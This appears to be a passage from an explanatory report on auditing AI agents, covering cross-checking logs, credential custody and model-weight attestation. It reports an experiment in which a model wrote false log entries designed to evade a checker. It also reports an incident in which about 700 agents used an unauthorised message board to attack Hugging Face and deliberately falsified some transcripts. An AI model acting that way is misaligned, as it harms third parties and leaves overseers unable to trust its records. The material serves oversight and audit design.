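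Omissions are especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether the deliberately false aider records were faithful, Claude picked out the invented paragraph in all 14 cases, because no test output in the record supported it. It called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful.

### Comparing the log with a second record

For a more reliable check, Dai and colleagues added a second writer, a separate process that kept its own ledger. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that ran on the agent's computer and the files that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

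1. It looked in the harness's record for each message in the ledger. If a message was missing, the harness had omitted it.
2. It looked in the ledger for each message in the harness's record. If the ledger had no match, the harness had invented or rewritten the message.

| Test | False or altered records found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs with deliberately false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
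| New records from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 before later exemptions) |
| Three harnesses with another vendor's model, and rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The false-alarm result in the middle row is weaker than it looks. The comparison has to exempt text that a harness may legitimately write without sending it to the model, such as the last tool result of a run. The researchers added some of these exemptions after reading the records, and without them the check would have flagged 37 unaltered records.

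The researchers fixed all the rules before producing any of the records in the last test, which makes its result of zero false alarms more convincing. (The first comparison did report missing messages in 15 of the 84 records, but SWE-agent had really omitted them.) The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatches, since the check flagged all 199 unaltered records from the last two tests when the researchers compared each one with the ledger of a different run.

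The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add 100 false passages that would escape detection. The 65 attempts that used new text all failed, but the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record all succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. At the lender, the equivalent would be copying a genuine "identity confirmed" result to a point in the run where no identity check took place. A stricter rule stopped this in a second round of attacks, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

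A harness can also give the model and the log the same false information. In 11 runs of a further experiment, the researchers' software changed failed tests to passes before the results reached the model or the ledger of model traffic. The second writer exposed the change in all 11 runs because it had separately recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure.

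### How far the experiment applies to the lender

The study covered five coding harnesses and fourteen software tasks of at most seven minutes each. The ledger's second writer cannot check the prompts that a harness writes, and if a harness alters the final tool result of a run, the ledger contains only the exit code to check it against. The ledger added only about a millisecond to each model call and needed 1.08 to 2.78 times the storage of the original records.

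The operator also runs the ledger, so the ledger alone cannot settle a dispute in which an applicant doubts the lender's honesty.

A lending agent raises another problem because its important facts come from outside companies. Suppose the harness changes a credit bureau's score from 640 to 540 before passing it to the model. The harness log and the ledger of model traffic would both contain 540, and no exit code would reveal the change. An auditor could detect it by checking the bureau's own log, which would contain 640.

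### What makes a claim about an agent checkable

The records an auditor needs depend on what the operator claims. Nobody can check "our agent is safe" against a log. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if someone specifies four things before looking at the evidence:

- the policy that the agent must follow, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one;
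- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The idea comes from professional auditing. Before accepting certain engagements, an auditor must establish that suitable criteria exist and that the evidence can be obtained.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported if every action it covers complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

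Zhao applies this to the firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of the firm's policy. That policy requires a person to approve a grant for the email in advance. The new claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch.

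| Evidence | Finding for the email | Verdict on the March claim from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | None | Undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| First email: the agent's log, authorization server and mail gateway agree | Complied | Undecidable until the auditor has matched every other email |
| Second email: a confirmation in the chat window, but no grant in the server's complete log | Violated the policy | Contradicted |
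| Third email: no grant number, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Fourth email: in the gateway's log but not in the agent's | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For the second email, the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, which contains only a user's name and a time. If the agent can write its own approvals, this entry does not show that a person approved anything. A grant, by contrast, comes from a server the agent does not control. For much the same reason, companies have one employee approve a payment and another make it. Neither a confirmation nor a grant shows whether the person understood what they were approving.

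The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but it lists three emails while the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which, so it would be wrong to report that the agent broke the policy. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, that could have settled the question.

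Zhao has not tested the method on a working agent.

### Why the operator's own log cannot support the claim

The proof compares two possible versions of March. In the first, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants. In the second, it sent the same two emails, then sent a third without a grant and left that email out of its log.

The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable". Because the third email never entered the log, the signatures and checkpoints are also identical and don't help the auditor tell the versions apart.

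The argument applies whenever the audited party could have left a violation out of its log without changing any independent record. It would not apply if every email had to pass through an independent gateway that recorded them all. Zhao also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The altered version of aider did invent an entry, but without that assumption a log is even less able to support the claim, because more versions of events fit the same entries.

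Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single email without a grant contradicts the claim that every email had one, provided the log of grants is complete. If the lender claims that all 15,000 of a month's decision letters went to the right address, it needs independent evidence for every letter, but an auditor can disprove the claim by finding one that was misdirected.

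If a system creates a record only when it makes a decision about an agent's action, it will have no record of actions that bypass it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes its evidence records as "complete by construction" because its system produces one for every such decision, but this can be true only of actions that pass through the system.

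### Where a second writer can sit

The lender has at least four places where someone or something other than the harness could record the refusal letter.

| Second writer | What its record could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The request to the mail service, with the recipient and the attachment's hash | Requests that take another route |
| Authorization server | The grant, who approved it and when | Whether the agent sent anything |
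| Model host | The model's request to send the letter, and the result that the harness passed back | Whether the harness carried out the request as written |
| Receiving service, here the mail company | That it accepted the message, for whom and when | Why the agent sent it, and possibly whether it was the agent at all |

The mail company's log is the best evidence that a message went out, because the lender controls neither the log nor the service. The lender should give the agent its own mail account, so that nobody reading the log can confuse the agent's messages with an employee's.

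The model vendor's copies of calls may have gaps. When Dai and colleagues tested two more harnesses, the vendor returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls.

In Zhao's case, other teams at the lender run the gateway and the authorization server. Their logs could expose a dishonest agent team, but in a dispute between the lender and an applicant, a second writer is useful only if it is outside the lender or at least sends its checkpoints outside.

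*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever operates the software that coordinates a group of agents responsibility for keeping the agents' audit trails coherent. This is practical because that operator can attach the same identifier to every step. But the same operator will often be the one under audit, so an auditor should get the other parties' logs directly from those parties.

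### How to reconcile two logs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender's log contains every credit bureau query from 12 March. The auditor would compare it with the bureau's log as follows:

1. Get both logs for the day directly from the companies that keep them, with a few extra minutes at each end in case the clocks disagree.
2. Match the entries by a shared identifier, such as the bureau's reference number.
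3. Compare the applicant and the score in each matched pair.
4. List the entries that appear in only one log, and look for an explanation of each.

Suppose the bureau's log has 506 queries, the harness log has 502, and 500 of them match. The harness may have failed to log the six queries that appear only in the bureau's log, or an employee may have sent them using the same key. The two that appear only in the harness log may not have reached the bureau because the connection failed, or the harness may have logged queries it never sent. Financial auditors also check whether the books contain every transaction and whether each recorded transaction took place.

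A mismatch in step 3 shows that at least one log is wrong but not which one. If the harness log has a score of 540 and the bureau's log has 640, the auditor might look for a third record, such as a copy of the bureau's original reply.

The lender should agree with the auditor in advance on which differences are harmless, because the experience of Dai and colleagues suggests there will be many. If the lender decides this during a dispute, it can explain away any entry it dislikes. Reconciling the logs every week would also help, because staff could still remember what caused a discrepancy and the other company would be less likely to have deleted its copy.

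### What two matching logs can still miss

Two logs can match even though both lack the same action. If the agent sent a letter through a mail account that the auditor didn't know about, neither the lender's gateway nor its usual mail company would have a record of it. The lender can reduce this risk by blocking every route except the gateway. In the strictest tests by Dai and colleagues, the harness could reach the outside world only through the logging software, and no other connection succeeded in 84 runs. But the auditor then needs separate evidence that the block was in place on the lender's network throughout the period.

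The writers could also collude. The lender and the bureau might both want to hide a mistaken score, and could change their logs to match. Adding a third writer means more people have to agree to lie, but they still could. The risk is greatest when one company controls all the writers, because it doesn't need anyone else to agree.

Even complete, honestly kept logs may contain false information. If a credit bureau sends the history of another person with the same name, every log will show the same wrong score. Matching records also cannot show whether an agent followed a rule such as "disclose no identifying information", because someone has to read the agent's emails and judge what they reveal.

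### An investigation that depended on OpenAI's records

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their investigation was an unusually large test of how much outsiders can learn from an agent developer's own records.

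*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only one or two agents were previously thought to have attacked the platform, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

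OpenAI supplied both of the investigation's main sources: a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

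For their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196. To test this set, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had small gaps, so they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

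This was a good test of completeness, but it could not detect messages missing from both sources. The agents also communicated in places the copy of the board did not cover, although the investigators believe these held only a small share of the messages.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had also deliberately made the record misrepresent what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious, small-scale trials, but could not rule out subtler cases. A hash chain would not have detected the false entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

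The investigators also could not rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed. In Zhao's terms, the claim that no agent altered the board is undecidable. An independent copy from earlier in the month could have shown whether agents altered the messages it contained.

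The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

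The agreed scope did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how far the break-in had spread. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws on the outside investigation, and OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

The transcripts matched an account from outside OpenAI on one point, Hugging Face's report that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July. For technical details of the break-in, the investigators relied on the timelines that Hugging Face and OpenAI had published.

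## Who holds the credentials an agent uses

The credit bureau's log for 12 March contained six queries that were missing from the lender's harness log. The bureau cannot tell whether the agent or an employee sent them, because its log records only which key was used, and anyone who has the key can use it. If the agent instead signs in to a service with a loan officer's login, the service's log records the agent's actions under the officer's name.

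According to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory internet draft, the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services the agent will use. Companies therefore fall back on one credential for all their agents, and the receiving service can't tell the agents apart.

Giving each agent its own credential solves this only if nobody else can use it. An auditor therefore needs to know who held the credential as well as whose name was on it.

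### Five arrangements

The table shows how the lender could hold its credential for the bureau.

| Arrangement | Who can read the secret | What the bureau's log can show | How to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key given to the agent | The harness, the machine's administrators and often any code the model runs | Which key made the query | Cancel the key at the bureau |
| Vault run by the lender | The vault's administrators, and the harness once it has fetched the key | Which key made the query | Cancel the key at the bureau |
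| Gateway that adds the key | The gateway and its administrators | Which key made the query | Block the agent at the gateway, or cancel the key |
| Vault run by the hosting provider | The hosting provider's systems | Which key made the query | Cancel the key at the bureau and remove it from the vault |
| Short-lived token for each task | Whoever holds the token, until it expires | Which agent made the query, and for whom | Stop issuing tokens and wait for the last one to expire |

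A static key is a fixed string that works until someone cancels it. Many agents get such keys through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A program called an MCP server carries out the tool calls. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most of these servers read their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. The credentials are often copied from a configuration file. Anyone who can read that file can copy the key, and the bureau's log will look the same whoever uses the copy.

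A vault is a service that stores secrets and releases them to authorised programs. If the lender runs one, the key does not have to be stored in a file on the agent's machine, and staff can replace it in one place. But once the harness has fetched the key, the vault cannot control what happens to it. The vault's log might show that the harness collected the key at 09:00, but not the 500 queries that followed. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, considers this approach unsuitable for agents because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent hand over the key.

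With a gateway, the agent never receives the key. Docker's *Credentials* describes a version for agents that run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox contains only a placeholder for the credential. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts each request, looks up the real credential and adds it before forwarding the request.

An attacker who hides instructions in a payslip can't make this agent reveal the key, but may still get it to send a query, and the gateway will add the key as usual. The gateway therefore needs rules, such as refusing queries about anyone without an open loan application. It can also log every use of the key and which agent made the request.

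Such a log is reliable only if the gateway itself establishes who is calling. In its advice on running agents for several users, AWS warns that callers who can supply any user ID can impersonate other users. It recommends taking the ID from the caller's verified login and logging the two together.

Some hosting providers now offer a vault and a gateway as one service. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a service in which the operator uploads a secret and cannot read it back. If code in the agent's sandbox uses the secret, the sandbox gets a placeholder, and Anthropic swaps in the real secret as the request leaves. The operator can restrict which addresses Anthropic may send the secret to. OpenAI offers a similar vault. With such a service, the lender doesn't have to run its own vault and gateway, but another company's systems can use the lender's bureau key.

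The placeholder doesn't protect a second token that the agent obtains by using a stored secret. Anthropic's system delivers that token to the sandbox in full. When several agents in one session connect to the same MCP server, they share the vault's credential for it, so the service's log may not show which agent acted.

When an operator replaces a secret, Anthropic's running sessions pick up the new one without a restart, while a sandbox at OpenAI keeps the old one until the operator starts a new session. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential doesn't cancel the original token with the company that issued it or stop a running session. If the lender suspected a theft, it would also have to cancel the key at the bureau.

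### Tokens that last for one task

Short-lived tokens can remove the need for a permanent key. They usually rely on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. An authorization server issues an access token that specifies what its holder may do, at which service and until when. In the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the token identifies the agent and any person or other system the agent acts for.

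The receiving service's log can then show, for example, that loan-agent-03 opened a file for a particular loan officer. Hosting providers have begun to support this. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced a feature that swaps a user's token for a narrower one carrying both the user's identity and the agent's.

The agent still has to prove who it is before it gets a token. If it did so with a permanent password, a thief could steal the password instead. Workload identity avoids this by giving each running program its own short-lived credential. Under SPIFFE, a widely deployed standard for workload identity, an issuing service checks facts about the program, such as where it is running, and then gives it a credential tied to a private key. The service automatically replaces the credential and key before they expire.

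Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they are hard to replace and don't show who is using them. They also forbid giving the model access to any credential, even a short-lived one. A thief can use an ordinary access token until it expires, but some tokens work only with a private key, which the thief would also have to steal. Carleton's draft still leaves open whether to require tokens of this second kind.

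Someone must also control the server that issues the tokens. An administrator with access to its signing key could create a token in any agent's name, much as the holder of a log's signing key could sign false entries. Short-lived tokens leave the lender with fewer secrets to protect, but the server's signing key is more powerful than any single bureau key.

### One credit query, from request to expiry

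Suppose the bureau accepts OAuth tokens, and the agent needs a credit report for application A-20931. This example adapts Carleton's design to a lender that runs its own agents. The times are invented, but the statement lasts five minutes, as Carleton's sample does.

| Time | What happens | Which log records it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30:00 | The lender's identity service checks the agent's software and server, and gives loan-agent-03 a SPIFFE credential valid for an hour | Identity service |
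| 10:41:57 | The harness uses that credential to request access to the bureau. The lender's token issuer signs a statement that names the agent and the bureau and is valid for five minutes | Harness and token issuer |
| 10:41:58 | The bureau's authorization server checks the signature and swaps the statement for an access token, also valid for five minutes, that permits only credit queries | Bureau's authorization server |
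| 10:42:03 | The harness sends the query through the lender's gateway with the token | Harness and gateway |
| 10:42:03 | The bureau checks the token and returns a score of 640 | Bureau's query log |
| 10:46:58 | The token expires | Perhaps none, but the bureau recorded the expiry time when it issued the token |

The bureau's query log now contains the agent's identifier, which would help the auditor trace the six unexplained queries. If the queries used tokens issued to loan-agent-03, the auditor would look for a fault in the harness log. If an employee had made them through a separate login, the auditor would find that login in the bureau's log.

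The bureau has to log enough to connect the steps. In Carleton's draft, the authorization server logs the statement's unique number, and the service that answers the query logs the agent's identifier. Matching these entries by time could be difficult for an agent that makes 500 queries a day, so the bureau should also log an identifier for the access token. It should not log the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use the token until it expired. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or a hash instead.

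Expiry does not cut off access immediately. Suppose the lender retires the agent at 10:42:30 and its issuer stops signing statements. The statement from 10:41:57 remains valid until 10:46:57. Unless the bureau accepts each statement only once, someone could exchange it again in the last second for a token that works until nearly 10:52. The retired agent could therefore keep its access for more than nine minutes, long enough for some 60 actions at about one every nine seconds.

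A warning sent directly to the bureau could end the access sooner. Kasselman and colleagues describe a standard for such messages and require any service that receives one to stop accepting the token without undue delay. But Carleton notes that there is still no standard message for telling other companies that an agent has been permanently retired.

Tokens can also be limited to one transaction. Suppose the agent asks a payment company to pay out a loan of €5,000. The payment company can replace the agent's access token with a transaction token for use among its internal systems. That token is tied to the €5,000 payment, so a thief who found it in an error log could not use it to pay out €50,000.

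### What a custody record should contain

A chain of custody for a credential documents who could use it at any moment and what they did with it. For the lender's bureau key, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of consumer credit. The security team runs the vault |
| Scope | Credit queries for open applications, by loan-agent-03 only |
| Issue | Requested by the agent's developers on 2 February, approved by the security team, created by the bureau the same day |
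| Each use | Time, run, key identifier and the bureau's reference number |
| Rotation | Replaced on 2 March. The old key stopped working at 18:00 |
| Revocation | Who cancelled the key, when and why, with the bureau's confirmation |
| Emergency access | Who used the key outside the normal route, who approved it, why, and what they did |

Hosting providers already log some changes to agents' credentials. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists more than 600 types of audit event, including several for the proxy that adds credentials to requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. These events record when someone creates, replaces or deletes a credential, or changes the addresses the proxy may send it to, but they never contain the secret itself. A replacement credential keeps the old one's name but gets a new identifier, so an auditor can tell which was in place on a given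 day.

Anthropic also has log events for a two-person process for adding credentials. An employee can submit a credential through a one-time link, but the proxy won't use it until an owner of the organisation's account enables it. Each step has its own event with a named actor, so the log would show who submitted the credential and who enabled it.

Uses of a credential are harder to count, because Anthropic's proxy records an event when it issues a new identity token but not when it reuses a stored one. If the proxy reused tokens, 500 requests could leave far fewer than 500 events, and an auditor who compared those events with the receiving service's log would find hundreds of apparent gaps even though no events had been lost. The details of each request are in a separate network log.

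AWS's records for its agent gateway have different gaps. AWS charges extra to log each call, and the entries lack its standard identity information because callers sign in with tokens instead of AWS credentials. An auditor searching by AWS user would probably miss these entries. AWS also redacts the contents of requests and responses, according to its *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*. The lender could show from such an entry that the agent called the bureau, but would need another log to show which applicant the query concerned.

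The lender can also lose a credential's record by deleting the credential from Anthropic's vault. If it archives the credential instead, Anthropic erases the secret but keeps the record for auditing. Anthropic can notify operators when someone archives or deletes a vault credential, or when an OAuth token fails to renew. Its list of notifications doesn't include the replacement of a secret, so the lender should keep its own record of each replacement.

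An agent's permissions can change while its credential stays the same. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for every change in what an agent may do, including the first permission, any extra approval, any narrowing, and revocation or expiry. An auditor who read these records in sequence could work out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:42 on 12 March, even if the lender had changed the agent's permissions twice since.

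Emergency access needs the most detailed records because it bypasses the normal controls. If the authorization server fails on a Saturday, an engineer might take a stored backup key and query the bureau by hand. The bureau's log would show only the backup key, so the lender would need its own record of the engineer's name, the reason and the queries. The lender should replace the key afterwards in case the engineer kept a copy. The hosting provider's staff may also have exceptional access. Anthropic records an event when one of its employees accesses a customer's data for a permitted reason, and an operator could ask other hosting providers to do the same.

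### How common static keys are

The most widely quoted figures come from the security company Astrix. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reported that 53% of open-source MCP servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens, which are similar keys tied to a user's account, and that only 8.5% used OAuth.

These percentages probably describe about 3,600 servers, not the 5,200 often cited. The researchers downloaded 5,200 code repositories, but about 30% did not contain a real MCP server. An AI model classified the servers from their README files, the introductory instructions that come with the code, and could not identify the credential type for another 26%. About 86% of the servers it could classify used static keys.

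The figures are reasonable evidence of what developers told users to do in 2025. They don't show how companies ran the servers, since a company could have followed the instructions or kept the same key in a vault. The sample favoured popular projects, and Astrix sells tools for managing such credentials. With the study, it released a free tool that fetches the key from a vault when the server starts. Skverer acknowledges that this doesn't reduce what the key can access or how long it lasts.

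Commercial products rely on static keys too. Okta's *Threat Research* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, can use one. An administrator creates a long-lived key, typically under a user's account or a service account, and uploads it to Microsoft. Copilot then sends the key with every request to that tool. The share of customers who choose this method could be lower.

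Companies seem unsure of their own controls. SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?* cites a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 40% of organisations had agents in production. Only 18% were highly confident that their systems could manage the agents' identities and permissions. Okta and SecureW2 also sell identity products, so all three companies have a commercial interest in the problem. Their findings also predate some newer options, such as AWS's token exchange.

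### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The companies had connected Salesforce, which hosts customer records, to Drift, an AI chat tool owned by Salesloft. Drift held the tokens so that it could read and update those records. Salesloft later reported that the attackers had got into its code repositories months earlier and then taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

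Google's security researchers found that the attackers ran large queries between 8 and 18 August, then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys. The attackers deleted some of their query jobs, but this did not erase Salesforce's logs, so customers could still investigate what the attackers had taken. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens.

The logs were less helpful for identifying who had acted, because the tokens were genuine and Salesforce recorded the queries under the customers' Drift connections. Google published the network addresses and software names the attackers had used, to help customers separate the attackers' queries from Drift's normal activity. The customers' own logs could not have shown the theft of the tokens, because it took place on systems the customers did not run.

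The thefts also exposed other credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose Salesforce data was among the stolen records, found 104 of its own access tokens in the text of customer support cases. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse.

These were OAuth tokens, so ending the use of static keys would not by itself protect the lender. Drift could keep renewing its access without asking the customers again, and the attackers had at least ten days to use that access. A five-minute token that could not be renewed would have been much less useful to them. The lender should record what each outside company's token to its systems permits and which network addresses normally use it, and should know how to cancel the token without that company's help.

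## Who holds the model weights, and how that is documented

The lender's record of the refusal letter lists the model as example-model-2026-02-10, a name the harness copied from the developer's reply. The lender cannot check whether the name is correct because the weights are on the developer's computers.

Whoever holds the weights can copy them, alter them and stop the model from running, and is also best placed to show which version produced an answer. The lender can do none of these things with its hosted model, although it has to answer to applicants for the agent's decisions.

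### Four arrangements

Encryption protects weights in storage and as they travel over a network, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to use them. Anthropic explains in a paper on running models confidentially that the calculations need direct access to the weights' values. A company that runs a model on ordinary servers can therefore generally copy it, even if its contract forbids this.

| Arrangement | Who can copy or alter the weights | Who can switch the model off | Who can show which model ran |
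|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's model on a third-party cloud | Developer, and the cloud company for the copy it runs | Cloud company, and the developer if their contract allows it | Cloud company |
| Open weights on the operator's machines | Anyone who downloads them, though each can alter only their own copy | Operator | Operator |
| Encrypted weights on a customer's machines | Developer, and nobody else if the hardware protection holds | Customer, or whoever controls the key | Customer and key holder together |

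Only AWS could tell an auditor which version of a model answered a call on Amazon Bedrock, because the model's developer has no access to the accounts where the model runs.

Open weights give the operator the most control. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that organisations need this control to adapt models and avoid depending on a single supplier. It also acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. In a dispute, the lender benefits mainly because nobody else can retire the model. The lender could keep the exact files from March and rerun an applicant's case in June, although the answer might vary. But it could also switch to different weights and leave the old model's name in its log.

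The encrypted arrangement is for customers that must keep their data in-house and developers that don't want to hand over a usable copy of their model.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

This arrangement needs a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's administrators cannot read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to GPUs, the chips that run most large models. This protects the weights in the processor, in the GPU's memory and on the connections between them.

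The hardware also produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of the software running in the environment. The evidence includes a measurement, a hash that identifies the software. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how a developer can use this evidence to decide who gets the key. If the lender ran a developer's confidential model on its own machines, the process would go like this:

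1. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. It puts the key and the conditions on a key server at the lender's site.
2. The lender configures its machines and starts the developer's software in a protected environment.
3. A verifier sends the environment a random number that it will use only once. The environment returns evidence from the processor and the GPU, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
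4. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, disabled security features and unapproved GPU settings.
5. The key server confirms who is asking and what the verifier found, then sends the key to the environment over a secure channel.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protection, released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, its proposed open format for the conditions (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, described the aim as protecting "the model from the customer".

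Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence required. Both the developer and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, sign it. The service accepts only a manifest it already trusts, so the lender could not substitute one with easier conditions. It also encrypts the model key so that only the environment that supplied the evidence can read it. An attacker who passed on another machine's evidence would receive a key they could not use.

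The environment must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the software has to stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory. The developer can therefore shut down a model running in someone else's building by withholding renewal.

The public demonstration tests only part of this. The service released the key for Siddique's request with an approved measurement and refused the one with the measurement of a modified program. But the evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the demonstration loaded no weights. The format's 91 public checks also passed, but they don't verify cryptographic evidence from GPUs. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE reports that it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. A developer would still need to test the machines its customer intends to use.

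### How the protection can fail

An approved program may still be unsafe. If the software that runs the model has a function for exporting the weights, it will still pass attestation as the approved software, and the customer can use that function to take a copy. Siddique advises developers to review the program for ways to export weights or keys. Wiping the key also depends on the program, and Siddique notes that a status change in the sample code does not prove that the key is gone from a real machine's memory.

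Theft of the hardware's signing key is harder to guard against. Each chip signs its evidence with a secret key, and someone who extracts that key can sign false evidence for an unprotected machine. The key server cannot detect that the evidence is false, because the signature is valid.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers by placing a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. With those keys, they could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running the GPU work outside the protected environment. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its technology does not aim to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope.

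That exclusion is more reasonable in a large cloud company's guarded data centre than in this arrangement, where the customer has the machine and is the party the developer wants to keep out.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone, without physical access, to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan generation of server processors. The signing keys for successive firmware versions derive from that secret, so an attacker who has it could forge evidence that a machine runs the newest firmware. A developer could refuse to release keys to Milan machines, but only after learning of the attack.

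Attestation should stop an ordinary employee of the customer from copying the weights, and it makes copying harder for everyone else. It is weak protection against a determined customer with a laboratory. The weights of a very valuable model would be safer in a data centre that neither the developer nor the customer controlled.

### Signing a model's files

A model is usually a folder containing the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Changing any of these can change the model's answers, so checking only the weights is not enough.

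*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing a model's whole folder. The format comes from the OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. To check a download, the lender hashes the files, compares the hashes with those in the manifest and verifies the signature.

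NVIDIA signs models in this way just before publishing them in its catalogue. The format works with several kinds of key, including self-signed certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and is tied to the verified identity of a developer or a training program. The signer then has no permanent key that could be stolen.

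A valid signature does not show that a model is safe or that its training data was sound. An attacker can sign a model containing a hidden fault, and the signature will still verify. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends treating each signed statement about a model as a claim by its producer, so users must first decide whether they trust that producer.

If the lender fine-tunes an open model on its past loans, the weights change and the original signature no longer matches them. The lender should sign the new version itself and record the hash of the original manifest, so an auditor can see which model it started from.

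### What a custody record for weights should contain

The table shows a possible custody record for that fine-tuned model, assuming that the lender stores it in encrypted form.

| Entry | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Nine files, including weights-01 with SHA-256 5c1d…08 | Whether a copy is exact | Whether anyone ran it |
| Signed manifest | Signed by the lender's model team on 4 February | Who vouched for the nine files as a set | Whether the model is accurate or fair |
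| Copies and locations | Two servers in Dublin and one backup | Where the known copies are | Copies that nobody registered |
| Access log | An engineer opened the weights on server 2 on 11 March at 14:05 | Who used the normal route to the files | Access by an administrator who bypassed that route |
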